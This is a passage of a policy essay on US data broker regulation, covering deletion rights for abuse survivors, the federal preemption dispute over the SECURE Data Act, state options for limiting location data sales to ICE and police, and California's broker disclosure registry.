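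A survivor needs the broker to delete the whole profile, including the phone's locations, because removing only the post office box would leave the name and mobile number, which could reveal the same connection. Californians can request that deletion through DROP if they enter their advertising ID. Connecticut's version is due to start in 2028, and people in most other states still have to contact brokers one at a time.

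New Jersey's Daniel's Law already gives some people stronger protection. Judges, police officers, child protection investigators and their families can require a business to stop disclosing their home addresses and unlisted phone numbers, and can sue if it refuses. Congress could give survivors a similar right, but that right would also have to cover phone locations.

### The dispute over preemption

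In 2026 members of Congress introduced the SECURE Data Act, a general consumer privacy bill that would displace many state laws. Thirteen attorneys general and California's privacy agency opposed it in a letter. Twelve of the attorneys general had signed the March letter on surveillance.

The attorneys general want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. According to *State Attorneys General Oppose Federal Data Privacy Bill*, they argued that the federal privacy bill defines sensitive data more narrowly than existing state laws and sets no limit on how long companies may keep data. It would give a company 45 days to correct a violation before anyone could take action against it. That might be reasonable for a late registration, but a broker cannot take back location history it has already sold. The bill would also end civil penalties in cases brought by states and exclude specialised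 agencies such as CalPrivacy from enforcement.

There is a reasonable case for one national standard. A company can count as a data broker in California but not in Oregon, and it has to learn each state's definitions, forms and deadlines. Registration fees range from $100 in some states to as much as $1.5 million in New Jersey. These differences are harder for small companies to manage. Most states have no broker law, so a national law could also protect millions of people who now have little control over what brokers sell.

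The attorneys general ask for a federal minimum, which would be enough to protect those people. Only preemption would spare companies from dealing with different rules in each state. But preemption could do serious harm, because Congress might displace California's deletion platform without creating anything as useful. As a compromise, Congress could standardise definitions and registration forms nationally while letting states keep stronger deletion rights and stricter limits on sales.

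The same disagreement extends to AI safety. In September 2026, all seventeen signers of the March letter joined nine other attorneys general, some of them Republicans, in asking Congress for federal oversight of AI safety testing. The September letter is mainly about accidents and dangerous AI systems, but its signers also asked Congress not to preempt state law, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

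### What states can do about government buyers

A state cannot forbid a federal agency from buying data. The Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against companies that deal with it. In United States v. Washington (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state workers' compensation law because it applied only to people doing federal work at a nuclear site.

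States have more freedom to regulate companies that sell to the federal government than to regulate the government itself. In North Dakota v. United States (1990), the Supreme Court let North Dakota require liquor suppliers to label and report what they shipped to military bases. A ban on selling precise location data to anyone would therefore have a better chance in court than a ban on selling it only to ICE.

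Several signers come from states that have passed general bans on selling certain data. Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut forbid the sale of precise location data, while Maryland and New Jersey forbid the sale of sensitive data more broadly. These laws might reduce federal purchases of residents' location data, but brokers could challenge the laws. State privacy laws also commonly let companies cooperate with law enforcement, and a broker might argue that a sale to ICE counts as cooperation. That would stretch the term, since ICE would be paying for a subscription to a database of people who are not suspected of anything.

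States can also require data brokers to disclose their sales to governments. California published its expanded registry on 24 March 2026, the day the attorneys general wrote to Congress. Brokers must now say whether, in the past year, they sold data to or shared it with the federal government, other states, law enforcement or developers of generative AI. Of the 33 brokers on EPIC's list, 13 named the federal government, 13 named state governments and six named law enforcement. The registry does not show which agency received the data or what the data was, so a congressional committee would still have to ask for those details.

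The attorneys general do not mention data purchases by state and local police, although these raise the same questions as federal purchases. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require police only to report them. Some of the forces that have used such tools, including the Los Angeles police, are in the signers' own states. A local officer who has a record of a phone's movements can arrest its owner just as a federal agent can, so it is hard to see why only the agent should need a warrant.

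Montana's SB 282, passed in 2025, generally stops state and local agencies from buying precise location data and other sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant or a court-approved subpoena to obtain. The law does not bind federal agents working in Montana. The seventeen attorneys general could ask their own legislatures for the same rule without waiting for Congress, and doing so would make their demand for a federal rule more convincing.

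Such a rule would still need enforcement. The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) reported that police in Los Angeles and agencies in three nearby counties had repeatedly broken state law by giving federal agencies data from licence plate readers. Police could share phone location data they had bought in the same way.
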